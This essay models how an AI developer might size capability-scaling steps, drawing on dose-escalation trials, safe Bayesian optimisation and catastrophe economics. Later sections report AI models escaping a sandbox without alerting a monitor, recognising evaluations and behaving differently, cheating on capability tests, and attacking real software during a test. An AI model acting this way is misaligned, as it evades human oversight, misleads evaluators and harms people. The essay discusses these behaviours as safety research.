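With a cap of 5 percent, for example, each step covers 5 percent of the probability that remains above the developer's present level. How far that is depends on the developer's belief about the threshold:

- **Exponential.** If the hazard rate is a constant *λ*, the step is −ln(1 − *p*)/*λ*, the same at every level.
- **Uniform.** If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere up to a maximum *M*, the step is *p*(*M* − *x*), which shrinks as the developer approaches the maximum.
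- **Pareto.** If the probability that the threshold lies above *x* is proportional to 1/*xᵃ* for some positive *a*, each step multiplies *x* by the same amount, (1 − *p*)^(−1/*a*).

The Pareto belief is closely related to the heavy-tailed belief discussed earlier. The next table applies the three beliefs to effective compute rather than its logarithm. The present model has 1 unit of effective compute, and a fourfold step from there carries a 5 percent risk under each belief. The highest possible threshold under the uniform belief is therefore 61 units.

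| Belief about the threshold | Units a 5% cap allows from 1 | From 4 | From 16 | Risk of a fourfold step from 1 | From 4 | From 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5% | 19% | 56% |
| Uniform | 3 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 5% | 21% | 100% |
| Pareto | 3 | 12 | 48 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The risk of a fourfold step stays the same from one model to the next only under the Pareto belief. Under either of the other two, a developer that always multiplies its compute by four takes on more risk each time.

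If compute is measured in doublings, a Pareto belief about the threshold becomes exponential, with the same hazard rate for every doubling. This is a natural assumption for someone with no idea how far away the threshold is, but many people expect dangerous abilities within a limited number of model generations. If the threshold is equally likely to lie in each of the next ten doublings, successive fourfold steps carry risks of 20, 25, 33, 50 and 100 percent. A developer that caps the risk of each step at 5 percent could first increase its compute by only half a doubling, to about 1.4 times its present level. After five doublings without crossing the threshold, it could multiply its compute by only about 1.2.

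The Pareto belief makes it easy to compare multiples, including the fourfold and sixfold testing intervals that developers have used. If a fourfold step carries a 5 percent risk, the chance of safely multiplying compute by *m* is 0.95 raised to the power ln *m*/ln 4. A twofold step then carries a risk of about 2.5 percent, a sixfold step about 6.4 percent and a tenfold step about 8.2 percent. The sixfold step adds about 1.7 times as much compute as the fourfold step (5 units rather than 3), but its risk is only about 1.3 times as high.

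A cap on the risk of each step does not limit the total risk. A developer that takes twenty steps, each with a 5 percent risk, has a 64 percent chance of crossing the threshold. It could also meet a 5 percent cap by splitting one step that carries a 20 percent risk into five shorter ones that each stay below 5 percent. A developer that cannot reverse a crossing therefore also needs a limit on the total distance.

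### How the cap compares with the cost formula

A cap can have an expected cost close to that of the best schedule if the developer takes costs into account when choosing it. In the example with *L* at 100, *c* at 1 and *d* at 4, the cap with the lowest expected cost is about 9.5 percent. Its expected cost is 20.5, the same as for the best equal steps. A 5 percent cap has an expected cost of 25.1, and a 1 percent cap has an expected cost of 101, almost all of which comes from tests.

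Kaio and Osaki made a similar comparison for a machine that lasts 200 units of time on average, where a check costs 20 and an undetected failure costs 1 per unit of time. The best possible schedule had an expected cost of 95.11. A schedule with the same probability of failure in every interval cost 95.39, only 0.3 percent more. That probability was about 38 percent, which was reasonable only because an undetected failure cost so little compared with a check. It would be much lower for a serious AI danger, where overshoot does far more harm relative to the burden of testing.

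As the hazard rate rises, a fixed cap shrinks the step faster than balancing the costs of overshoot and testing does. An approximation in *Inspection Policies* makes the best interval inversely proportional to the square root of the hazard rate, so a fourfold rise halves the step. Under a fixed cap, the same rise cuts the step to about a quarter. A developer that leaves its cap unchanged as the threshold comes closer will therefore test more often than costs alone would justify.

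### Dose escalation in cancer trials

Doctors face a comparable problem when they first give a new cancer drug to people. In these phase I trials, they start with a dose they believe is safe and raise it from patient to patient, without knowing which dose will be too toxic. If the increases are very small, more patients get a dose too low to help them, and most of these patients have advanced cancer and few other options. Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009), in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials*, say the guiding principle is to avoid giving too many patients ineffective doses while preserving safety and enrolling patients quickly.

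Doctors running a phase I cancer trial look for the maximum tolerated dose, at which a chosen proportion of patients, often a third, would suffer severe side effects. *Cancer phase I clinical trials* (Babb, Rogatko and Zacks, 1998) proposed a method called escalation with overdose control, which aims to reach this dose as fast as possible while limiting the predicted proportion of patients who receive more than it.

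*Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) explains the procedure. Researchers begin with a probability distribution for the maximum tolerated dose and give the first patient the lowest available dose. If that patient has a severe reaction, the researchers stop the trial. Otherwise, they update the distribution after each result and give the next patient the dose that has a probability *α* of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose. This is the same rule as the cap on crossing probability, with *α* in place of *p*.

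Choosing *α* implies a judgment about how bad an overdose is compared with an underdose. Tighiouart and Rogatko show that the method gives the best dose for someone who regards each unit of overdose as (1 − *α*)/*α* times as bad as a unit of underdose. At *α* = 0.25, an overdose is three times as bad. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with a 5 percent cap treats a unit of overshoot as 19 times as bad as a unit of capability forgone, and one with a 1 percent cap, 99 times as bad.

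Doctors have used the method in clinical trials. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) describes a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib that gave each new patient the largest dose with less than a 25 percent chance of carrying a severe-reaction risk above 33 percent. In a 1999 trial of the drug R115777, Tighiouart and Rogatko's team started with *α* at 0.3 and gradually raised it to 0.5, because they expected large overdoses to become less likely as they learned more. After 33 patients, the next patient's dose was 328 milligrams per square meter of body surface, but the 95 percent interval for the maximum tolerated dose still ran from about 160 to 536.

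The researchers' starting belief also affected how quickly they could raise the dose. Tighiouart and Rogatko note that if they assume an upper limit on the maximum tolerated dose, and no patient has a severe reaction, their increases get smaller and smaller. If the true maximum is above that limit, they never reach it. Steps shrink in the same way under the uniform belief. The team later worked with distributions with no upper limit.

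### How the method compares with fixed increments

*Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015) compared overdose control with fixed increments by simulating each design 1,000 times in each of nine scenarios. In one fixed-increment design, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, doctors double the dose for each new patient until the first moderate side effect, then treat patients in groups of three and raise the dose by 50 percent at a time. For overdose control, the researchers set *α* at 0.25 and aimed for the dose at which 33 percent of patients would have a severe reaction.

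With overdose control, the average proportion of patients who had severe reactions never exceeded 34 percent in any main scenario, but with fixed increments it approached 50 percent in the worst ones, where the starting dose was already the maximum tolerated dose and the first increase was therefore an overdose. Across all the main scenarios, however, fixed increments produced fewer severe reactions, an average of 22.8 percent. They often left patients on doses that were too low, and overdose control gave more patients a dose within 15 percent of the right one in every main scenario. Overdose control exceeded its target in some scenarios where toxicity rose slowly with dose. The researchers who made the comparison had helped to develop overdose control.

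Rogatko and colleagues ran the simulations after a dispute with the FDA. In 2012 the agency rejected their plan to use overdose control for the drug OVI-117. It told them to limit each dose increase to 100 percent, and to 50 percent after the first moderate side effect. They argue that fixed increments are still used because of tradition rather than evidence.

The FDA's limit does address a weakness in the method, which caps the probability of an overdose but not its size. The OVI-117 trial allowed doses from 130 to 3,500 milligrams per square meter. With the uniform starting belief from the simulations and *α* at 0.25, a safe result at 130 would lead to a second dose of about 970, more than seven times the first. If the maximum tolerated dose were 300, the second patient would receive over three times that amount. An AI developer could likewise keep the chance of crossing the threshold low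 and still overshoot it by a long way. It could guard against this by also setting a maximum step size and using whichever limit allows the shorter step.

### What drug trials have that AI scaling lacks

An overdose in a phase I trial usually harms one patient or a small group, and doctors can give the next patient less. Researchers can therefore accept a 25 percent chance of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose, at which a third of patients are already expected to have severe reactions. Accepting the same chance would be reckless for a step that might cause a catastrophe.

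Those reactions also make the method accurate. Doctors usually wait three to six weeks before changing the dose, and in that time they see mild, moderate and severe side effects, which show how toxicity rises. An AI developer with a low cap expects to see no crossings, and a silent crossing would look like a safe step. The developer's estimate then depends mostly on its starting belief, and the choice among the three beliefs can change the next step from 2 units of compute to 48.

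Doctors also control the dose exactly and give every patient the same drug, whereas AI developers control only compute. A step limited to four times the compute may therefore be a much larger step in capability, as the jump in performance from reasoning models showed.

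## Setting the step from a measured safety margin

In the calculations so far, a test either finds a crossing or finds nothing. A developer would have more information if a measurable safety margin shrank on the way to the danger threshold, much as mild side effects warn doctors in a drug trial. It could then estimate how much further it can scale before that margin runs out.

Suppose a developer relies on a monitoring system to catch its model's attempts at sabotage and judges that the system must catch at least 60 percent of them. The system catches 90 percent of the present model's attempts. The *margin* is the difference, 30 percentage points, and the danger threshold is the capability level at which the margin reaches zero.

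### How SafeOpt finds safe options

In machine learning, safe exploration is the study of how a system can learn by trial and error when some trials could do serious harm. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) proposed an algorithm for this called SafeOpt. One application was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where some electrode settings help recovery and others set it back or cause pain.

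In SafeOpt, each setting *x* has an unknown score *f*(*x*). The algorithm looks for a setting with a high score but must never try one that scores below a fixed minimum *h*. Sui and colleagues call this task "hopeless" without further assumptions. They assume that the user knows at least one safe setting to start from, that the scores vary smoothly enough to fit a statistical model called a Gaussian process, and that the score changes by at most a known amount *L* per unit of distance between settings.

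The algorithm then repeats four operations:

1. It uses the measurements so far to compute a confidence interval for the score of each setting.
2. It certifies a new setting *x*′ as safe if *ℓ*(*x*) − *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h* for some setting *x* that it has already certified. Here *ℓ*(*x*) is the lower end of the confidence interval at *x*, and *d* is the distance between the two settings.
3. Among the certified settings, it picks out those that might be the best and those where a good result could allow it to certify more settings.
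4. It tries whichever of these has the widest confidence interval.

If the assumptions hold, then with a high probability that the user chooses, every setting the algorithm tries is safe. It also finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach, but it may never find the best overall because unsafe settings may lie in between. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on data from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. A standard algorithm with no safety rule soon chose settings below the minimum, while SafeOpt safely explored a large share of the settings within its reach.

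The method is simpler when the options lie along a single line, as capability levels do. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) points out that the certified region is then always an interval, which can grow only at its ends. The largest step a developer can certify is the distance from its present level to the upper end of that interval.

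### The largest step that a margin allows

Applied to one scale, SafeOpt's test for certifying a new setting becomes a short formula:

largest step = (measured margin − test error) / steepest possible decline

In the monitoring example, suppose the test error is at most 0.06 and the margin can shrink by at most 0.08 per doubling of effective compute. The developer can count on a margin of 0.24, which is enough for three doublings, or eight times the effective compute. The next table varies the error and the decline per doubling. All the figures are illustrative.

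| Measured margin | Test error | Steepest decline per doubling | Largest step in doublings | Multiple of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 3 | 8x |
| 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 3.4 | 10x |
| 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 2.8x |
| 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.7x |
| 0.30 | 0.06 | No known limit | 0 | None |

More testing lengthens the step only a little. If the monitoring system catches about 90 percent of attempts, the developer needs roughly 96 trials to measure that rate to within 0.06 (with 95 percent confidence) and 384 to measure it to within 0.03. Running four times as many trials would lengthen the step by less than half a doubling. If the decline could be twice as steep, the largest step would be half as long.

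When the developer can measure its margin, dividing a distance into steps lowers the risk, unlike when crossing is fatal and gives no warning. Suppose the margin falls by only 0.04 per doubling, half the assumed maximum. After a first step of three doublings, the developer measures a margin of 0.18, which allows another 1.5 doublings. The next measurement allows 0.75, and the steps keep halving as the developer approaches a level six doublings above its starting point, where the margin equals the test error. A single step of six doublings would also have been safe, but only by luck, because at the assumed maximum rate of decline the developer would have crossed the threshold after 3.75 doublings.

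In this example, assuming an overcautious maximum decline slows the developer but does not change how far it can go. If it had assumed a maximum decline of 0.16, its first step would have been 1.5 doublings and each later step three-quarters as long as the one before. It would still have approached the same level, but would have needed seven steps instead of three to get past five doublings.

### How steep the decline could be

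A developer that sizes its steps this way has to know how fast the margin could shrink, though it no longer has to guess where the threshold is. It can measure how much the margin fell between its past models, but the largest fall so far may not be the largest possible. In one simulation, Sui and colleagues estimated *L* by sampling random functions from the same distribution as the ones SafeOpt would explore, but a developer cannot sample other ways its own scaling might turn out.

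A limit that is certain to hold may be too strict to use. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that the worst-case value of *L* is typically so large that SafeOpt cannot expand its safe region. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that some popular variants of the algorithm leave *L* out when they compute the safe region. These variants can rely on the confidence intervals alone, an option that Sui and colleagues also describe. The intervals still depend on an assumption about how smoothly the score varies, so a sudden drop could make them wrong too.

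Sudden drops in the safety margin are a concern in AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has measured a large drop in how well monitoring works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

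In one of the institute's experiments, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that in the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards turned off, and it refused to try in 64 percent of all episodes. Even so, a rise of at least 30 percentage points would use up the whole margin in the monitoring example.

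The figures do not include how much effective compute separated the models, so the decline per doubling cannot be calculated from them. The trend is not a steady decline either, because the newest model the institute tested, identified only by a code name, escaped in 32 percent of its attempts. A developer that thinks a fall of 0.30 within one doubling is possible should limit its steps to 0.8 doublings, even while its readings are falling slowly.

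A developer that can't rule out a steeper decline could instead estimate how likely one is. If it estimates a 10 percent chance that the margin will fall by more than 0.08 per doubling, a step of three doublings has at most a 10 percent risk of crossing the threshold, provided the test error stays within its limit. The developer can then compare that risk with the cap it has set for a single step.

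### Why an agent cannot safely try everything

SafeOpt stays safe partly because it gives up on finding the best option overall. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent that keeps pursuing this goal will be destroyed or incapacitated in a dangerous world. Their agent picks an action at each moment, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in any environment with computable rules, its behavior eventually becomes as good as possible from wherever it has ended up.

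This standard doesn't count early mistakes against the agent, and even an agent stuck in a trap meets it as long as it makes the best of the trap. But Cohen and colleagues show that the standard forces the agent to keep trying everything. Suppose the agent tries some course of action ten times and then never again. Its experience so far is consistent with a world in which the eleventh try would bring the highest reward forever. In that world, the agent would fall short of the best possible behavior, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after a hundred tries or a million.

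Suppose the agent keeps getting opportunities to do something that has at least a fixed chance *ε* of destroying it. Its chance of surviving *n* tries is at most (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which falls toward zero. If *ε* is 1 percent, the chance of destruction is at least 63 percent after 100 tries and more than 99 percent after 500. Eventually the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for having no recognizable opportunity left to destroy itself. They prove a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

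The proof relies on the No Heaven Assumption, that no course of action in the true environment keeps reward close to its maximum forever. Without it, an agent that had found such a course could stop exploring. The existing asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review would be destroyed or incapacitated even if the assumption were false.

The theorem concerns an agent that explores forever, whereas a developer can take a few steps and stop. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every developer that keeps scaling will cause a catastrophe. The argument also depends on the risk per try not shrinking toward zero. If successive steps carried risks of 1 percent, 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent and so on, the total risk would stay below 2 percent however many steps there were. But the theorem does imply that a developer that wants to survive can't keep testing higher levels until it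 is certain it hasn't missed something better.

An agent that weighs costs and benefits can reach the same conclusion. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50 percent chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is below 1 percent. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent does better to stop exploring.

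Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and, in the long run, does at least as well as the mentor. The approach requires a mentor that can be trusted not to cause a disaster. A developer at the frontier has no such mentor for the next capability level, because nobody has reached that level yet.

### Learning with an option to abstain

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act. In each round, the agent receives an input and either abstains, which gives zero reward and teaches it nothing, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. The reward for committing is at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. As in SafeOpt, the agent knows a safe point and a limit on how fast outcomes can worsen with distance from it. Here, committing gives a higher reward than abstaining on familiar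 inputs, and the reward can change by at most *L* per unit of distance from them.

Liaw and Plaut measure performance by *regret*, the total reward an agent misses compared with always making the better choice. An agent that commits in the first round without checking how unfamiliar the input is can have infinite expected regret after that round if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite.

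Their other negative result shows that caution cannot always help. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every input is 1,000 units away from anything familiar, and *L* is 1. The agent might then gain 1 every time it commits or lose 999 every time, and it can find out which only by committing. If the two cases are equally likely, committing even once brings an expected regret of about 500, and so does never committing. In general, when every input is that far away, no method can keep regret from growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

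When most inputs are closer, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does better. It draws a boundary around the familiar inputs, always abstains outside it, and divides the inside into small cells. It commits in each cell until doing so proves harmful. For any fixed distribution of inputs, regret per round eventually falls toward zero. When few inputs are distant, total regret grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power 2/3 in one dimension and 11/12 in ten, so learning is much slower with more dimensions. This could matter for AI if safety depends on many separate abilities instead of a single capability level.

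Both results support taking steps short enough that evidence from the present model still applies to the next one. A fiftyfold increase in effective compute might leave a developer like the agent with only distant inputs, with no safe way to find out whether to go ahead. The comparison is limited because the agent gets many rounds to learn, while a developer may train only a few large models. Abstaining is also perfectly safe in Liaw and Plaut's model, but a developer that pauses still faces the state hazard of its present models.

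The algorithm is also more permissive than SafeOpt, which tries an option only if the evidence shows it to be safe. Inside its boundary, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm tries an option until the evidence shows it to be harmful. This is reasonable if the agent can later make up for the worst loss inside the boundary. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model, the agent can make up for any single loss given enough rounds. Nothing could make up for human extinction, so a developer facing that risk should follow SafeOpt's stricter rule.

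### Warning signals from rising variance

Even when nobody knows how steeply safety might decline, there may be a statistical sign that a threshold is near. Ecologists and climate scientists look for such signs in systems that are about to change state. Such a system is like a ball in a valley that gets shallower as conditions worsen. As the valley flattens, the ball takes longer to roll back after each random knock and wanders further from the bottom. Its position therefore varies more as the system nears the tipping point, where the valley disappears.

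Variance can rise for other reasons, such as stronger random knocks. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, presents a method called TIPMOC that distinguishes an approaching tipping point from an ordinary upward trend. For several common types of tipping point, theory predicts that the variance *V* rises along a curve of the form

*V*(*u*) = *a*(*u*_c − *u*)^(−*γ*) + *b*

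where *u* is the condition that is slowly changing and *u*_c is the tipping point. The exponent *γ* is 1/2 or 1, depending on the type, and *a* and *b* are constants. TIPMOC fits both this curve and a straight line to the readings so far. It raises an alarm when the curve fits much better three times in a row, and its estimate of the tipping point is the value of *u* at which the fitted curve goes to infinity.

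Masuda tested the method on a simulated system with a tipping point at about 3.08. The alarm came before the tipping point in all 100 runs, but the estimates of where the tipping point was were less reliable. In one run, the alarm came at 2.70 and the estimate was 3.19, so someone who used the estimate as a stopping point would have passed the tipping point. When the alarm came very early, the estimate was well short of the true value.

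An abrupt change may come without this warning. The variance rises because a stable state gradually weakens, and some dangerous properties may not depend on such weakening. For example, AI research could become fully automated without anything becoming less stable beforehand. Masuda also notes that a random disturbance can push a system into a new state before it reaches the tipping point.

Long steps can also cause a developer to miss the signal. TIPMOC starts fitting after eight readings in these simulations and needs three favorable comparisons in a row, so it can't raise an alarm before the tenth reading. Ten models spaced one doubling apart span a 512-fold increase in effective compute, and a developer that takes fourfold steps would need a far larger increase. The developer could instead train a closely spaced series of smaller models, but these might all be too far below the threshold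 to show any rise in variance. Masuda's simulations don't involve AI models, and it is unclear which measurements of a model, if any, would vary in the required way. An alarm would be a good reason to stop, but the absence of one doesn't show that the next step is safe.

### When the model recognizes the test

The test error of 0.06 in the monitoring example comes from chance variation, which a developer can reduce by running more trials. More trials do not help if the readings are all wrong in the same direction, as can happen when a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would.

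Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Considering this possibility does not necessarily change what the model does.

There is also evidence that awareness of being tested sometimes affects a model's choices. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as its words. The audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate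 of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

Tests can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model able to deceive and to recognize tests could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently in use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier Anthropic model tried to attack real people's software during a cybersecurity test. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model might therefore behave worse in a test than it would if it believed the consequences were real.

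Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad behavior on these grounds. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when they asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people.

Measurements of capability can be wrong too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. A model that completes a hard task by exploiting a flaw in the test may seem more capable than it is.

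A developer that can estimate an upper limit for this kind of error should subtract that limit from the margin, along with the chance error. It can estimate the error by repeating the test while altering the model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do this. If the margin in the monitoring example fell from 0.30 to 0.22 under such a test, the largest step would shrink from three doublings to two. The corrected margin could still be too high, because the alteration may not suppress all of the model's awareness.

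The error does more damage if it grows as models become more capable, because it then distorts the measured decline as well as the margin. Suppose the true margin falls by 0.08 per doubling, but each doubling also makes the model better at recognizing tests, which adds 0.03 to the measured margin. The developer then measures a decline of only 0.05 per doubling. If it treats that as the steepest possible decline, a measured margin of 0.30 with an error of 0.06 seems to allow 4.8 doublings, or about 28 times the effective compute. Even if the first measurement was exact, the developer would cross the threshold after 3.75 doublings.

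## What waiting after a step can reveal

A developer that doesn't fully trust its tests can also wait after each step to see whether anything goes wrong. If crossing the danger threshold is immediately fatal, the developer learns nothing more by waiting. Waiting is informative after a silent crossing, in which the model is already dangerous but has not yet done its damage.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has passed a given level, even months later. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked back at the models Anthropic had in July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated AI research.

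### What a quiet period teaches

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability *q* that its latest step crossed the danger threshold, and that a crossing leads to catastrophe at a constant hazard rate of *D* per month. Quiet months then count as evidence in the same way as quiet periods in Gerlagh and Liski's model. After *t* of them, the probability that the developer has crossed is

*q* × e^(−*Dt*) / (*q* × e^(−*Dt*) + 1 − *q*)

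Each quiet month multiplies the odds of having crossed the threshold by e^(−*D*). If *q* is 10 percent and *D* is 0.5, that factor is about 0.61, and the probability of having crossed falls to about 2.4 percent after three quiet months and 0.6 percent after six.

Waiting doesn't undo a crossing, and the state hazard that Gan describes accrues throughout the wait. In this example, the catastrophe has a 9.5 percent chance of happening during the six months, and the reassuring 0.6 percent applies only if it doesn't. If a developer would use its model the same way and take the same next step regardless, it gains nothing from seeing no catastrophe, though it may gain from safety research done in the meantime.

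The formula also assumes that the developer knows *q* and *D*. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no idea how often a program fails. After any period without failure, this observer should give only even odds that the program will last another period of the same length. Six months without failure would then leave a 50 percent chance of a failure in the next six, compared with about 0.5 percent in the example above. The example is reassuring mostly because of what the developer believed before waiting.

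### Why recent steps leave more doubt

If a developer has taken several steps, it may have crossed the threshold on any of them. The economists Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, a paper forthcoming in the *Review of Economic Studies*, call the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, the *legacy* of the past. If *m* is the highest level reached so far and *F*(*m*) is the original probability that the threshold lies at or below it, then

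legacy = 1 − (1 − *F*(*m*))/*p*

Here *p* is the probability, judged at the start, of getting this far without a catastrophe. With a single step, the formula is the same as the earlier one. With several, each step contributes a share of the doubt, and that share shrinks as time passes after that step.

Two developers at the same level can therefore face very different risks. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) compares a path that rises early and then stays almost flat with one that stays low and then rises sharply. Survival is strong evidence of safety on the first path, because a catastrophe triggered by the early rise would probably have happened by now. It is much weaker evidence on the second, because a catastrophe triggered by the late rise has had almost no time to happen.

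Suppose again that the threshold is equally likely to lie in each of the next ten doublings and that *D* is 0.5. Each developer in the table scales up by two doublings within six months, so each has a 20 percent chance of crossing the threshold.

| Path | Chance of catastrophe within the six months | Legacy at six months if there has been none |
|---|---|---|
| Both doublings at the start, then a wait | 19.0% | 1.2% |
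| One at the start, one after three months | 17.3% | 3.3% |
| A steady rise over the six months | 13.7% | 7.3% |
| Both doublings at the very end | 0% | 20% |

The early riser ends with the best evidence because it has already been exposed to most of the danger, all of which is still ahead for the late riser.

The early riser's next step is riskier than the late riser's. The early riser is almost sure that the threshold lies somewhere in the remaining eight doublings, so another doubling carries a 12 percent risk of crossing it. For the late riser that risk is 10 percent, because there is a one-in-five chance that it has already crossed the threshold. The late riser is still in the worse position, since its total chance of having crossed after another doubling would be 30 percent, compared with 14 percent for the early riser.

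### When to go on and when to hold back

Liski and Salanié ask what a planner should do when a catastrophe may already have been triggered. Their planner controls some quantity, such as the number of people infected in a pandemic. If the quantity ever exceeds an unknown threshold, a catastrophe follows after a random delay. Lowering the quantity afterward cannot prevent the catastrophe, but it can reduce the damage. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice who turns back toward the shore after the first crack.

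The best policy depends on the level where the planner would stop if she knew that nothing had been triggered so far, and the level she would aim for if she knew that a catastrophe was coming.

If the second level is higher, retreating would do little to limit the damage. A planner who starts low should keep going up and stop somewhere between the two levels, at a point where

*g*(*Q*) = *D*/(*D* + *r*) × [(1 − *π*) × *h*(*Q*) × *K*(*Q*) + *π* × *K*′(*Q*)]

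On the left, *g*(*Q*) is the gain from going slightly above level *Q*. On the right, *r* is the discount rate, *π* is the legacy, *h* is the hazard rate of meeting the threshold, *K* is the damage if a catastrophe strikes at that level, and *K*′ is the extra damage from being slightly higher. The first term in the brackets is the harm from possibly triggering a catastrophe, which matters only if none is under way. The second is the harm from making a pending catastrophe worse.

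When retreat does little good, *K*′ is small, so a higher legacy makes the planner less cautious. For example, if the legacy is 50 percent, a step with a 10 percent risk of crossing a threshold that still lies ahead adds only 5 percentage points to the total risk. Liski and Salanié call this attitude fatalism. In one of their pandemic simulations, infections start at 32 units. The planner would stop at 50 if she were sure that no collapse was pending and at 110 if she were sure that one was. The more she suspects a collapse at the start, the further she lets infections rise. In a similar model of carbon emissions, if the legacy is above a critical value, the best policy sets no limit and is certain to trigger the catastrophe.

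If damage rises steeply with the level at which the catastrophe strikes, a planner with a high legacy should instead retreat first, wait while the legacy fades, and then go back up. Her long-run level doesn't depend on the initial legacy. If she has already gone beyond the level at which she would stop with no legacy, she returns to her previous maximum and goes no higher. In another simulation, infections start at 230 units and the planner immediately orders a complete lockdown. She relaxes it as time passes without a collapse, and infections climb back to 230. A higher initial legacy makes the lockdown longer.

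Which case applies to an AI developer depends on what it can achieve by withdrawing a model. If thieves already have the model's weights, or if the catastrophe would be total whatever the level, withdrawing the model gains little once a catastrophe is pending. If the harm would come from the developer's own copies, withdrawing the strongest model may reduce the harm or even prevent it, which Liski and Salanié's planner can never do. The second case then suggests limiting a new model's use most strictly in its first months, when the legacy is highest, and relaxing the limits later.

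Liski and Salanié assume that retreating doesn't change the delay before a catastrophe, so their planner learns as much from a quiet month in lockdown as from any other. But a developer that restricts its model probably lowers the hazard, which also makes a quiet month less informative. If restrictions cut the monthly hazard *D* from 0.5 to 0.05, six quiet months lower a 10 percent probability of having crossed the threshold only to 7.6 percent, instead of 0.6 percent. The developer would be safer during those months but would know little about what will happen when it lifts the restrictions.

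### Why near-certainty of having crossed can reduce caution

Guillouet and Martimort study a decision-maker whose activity brings a benefit at each moment but adds permanently to a stock, such as carbon in the atmosphere. She can slow the activity but can't reduce the stock. Once the stock passes an unknown tipping point, a catastrophe that would end all further benefits becomes possible, with a constant hazard rate. She can't see when the stock passes that point. If she ignored the future, she would choose what they call the myopic level of activity.

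Three effects determine how far below that level she should stay:

- **Irreversibility.** While the tipping point may still be ahead, anything she adds to the stock brings her closer to it for good. This is a reason for restraint even if she knows exactly where it is.
- **Pseudo-learning.** Each quiet period makes it more likely that the tipping point is still ahead. She then has more to protect, so she should be more careful. The early riser in the table above is in this position.
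- **End of support.** As she nears the highest level at which the tipping point could lie, she becomes almost sure that it is behind her. Restraint can no longer prevent a crossing that has probably already happened, so her activity rises toward the myopic level.

In one example, there is a 90 percent chance that a decision-maker has already passed the tipping point and a 10 percent chance that it lies 10 units ahead. Once the tipping point is crossed, the hazard rate of disaster is 1 per period. Her myopic pace, which ignores future consequences, is 2 units per period. She begins at 1.85 units per period, while someone who knew that the tipping point was 10 units ahead would begin at 0.59. After about 4.9 periods without a disaster, the probability that she has crossed has fallen from 90 to 6 percent. From then until she reaches 10 units, she moves more slowly than the informed person would,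 partly because she has already covered more of the distance.

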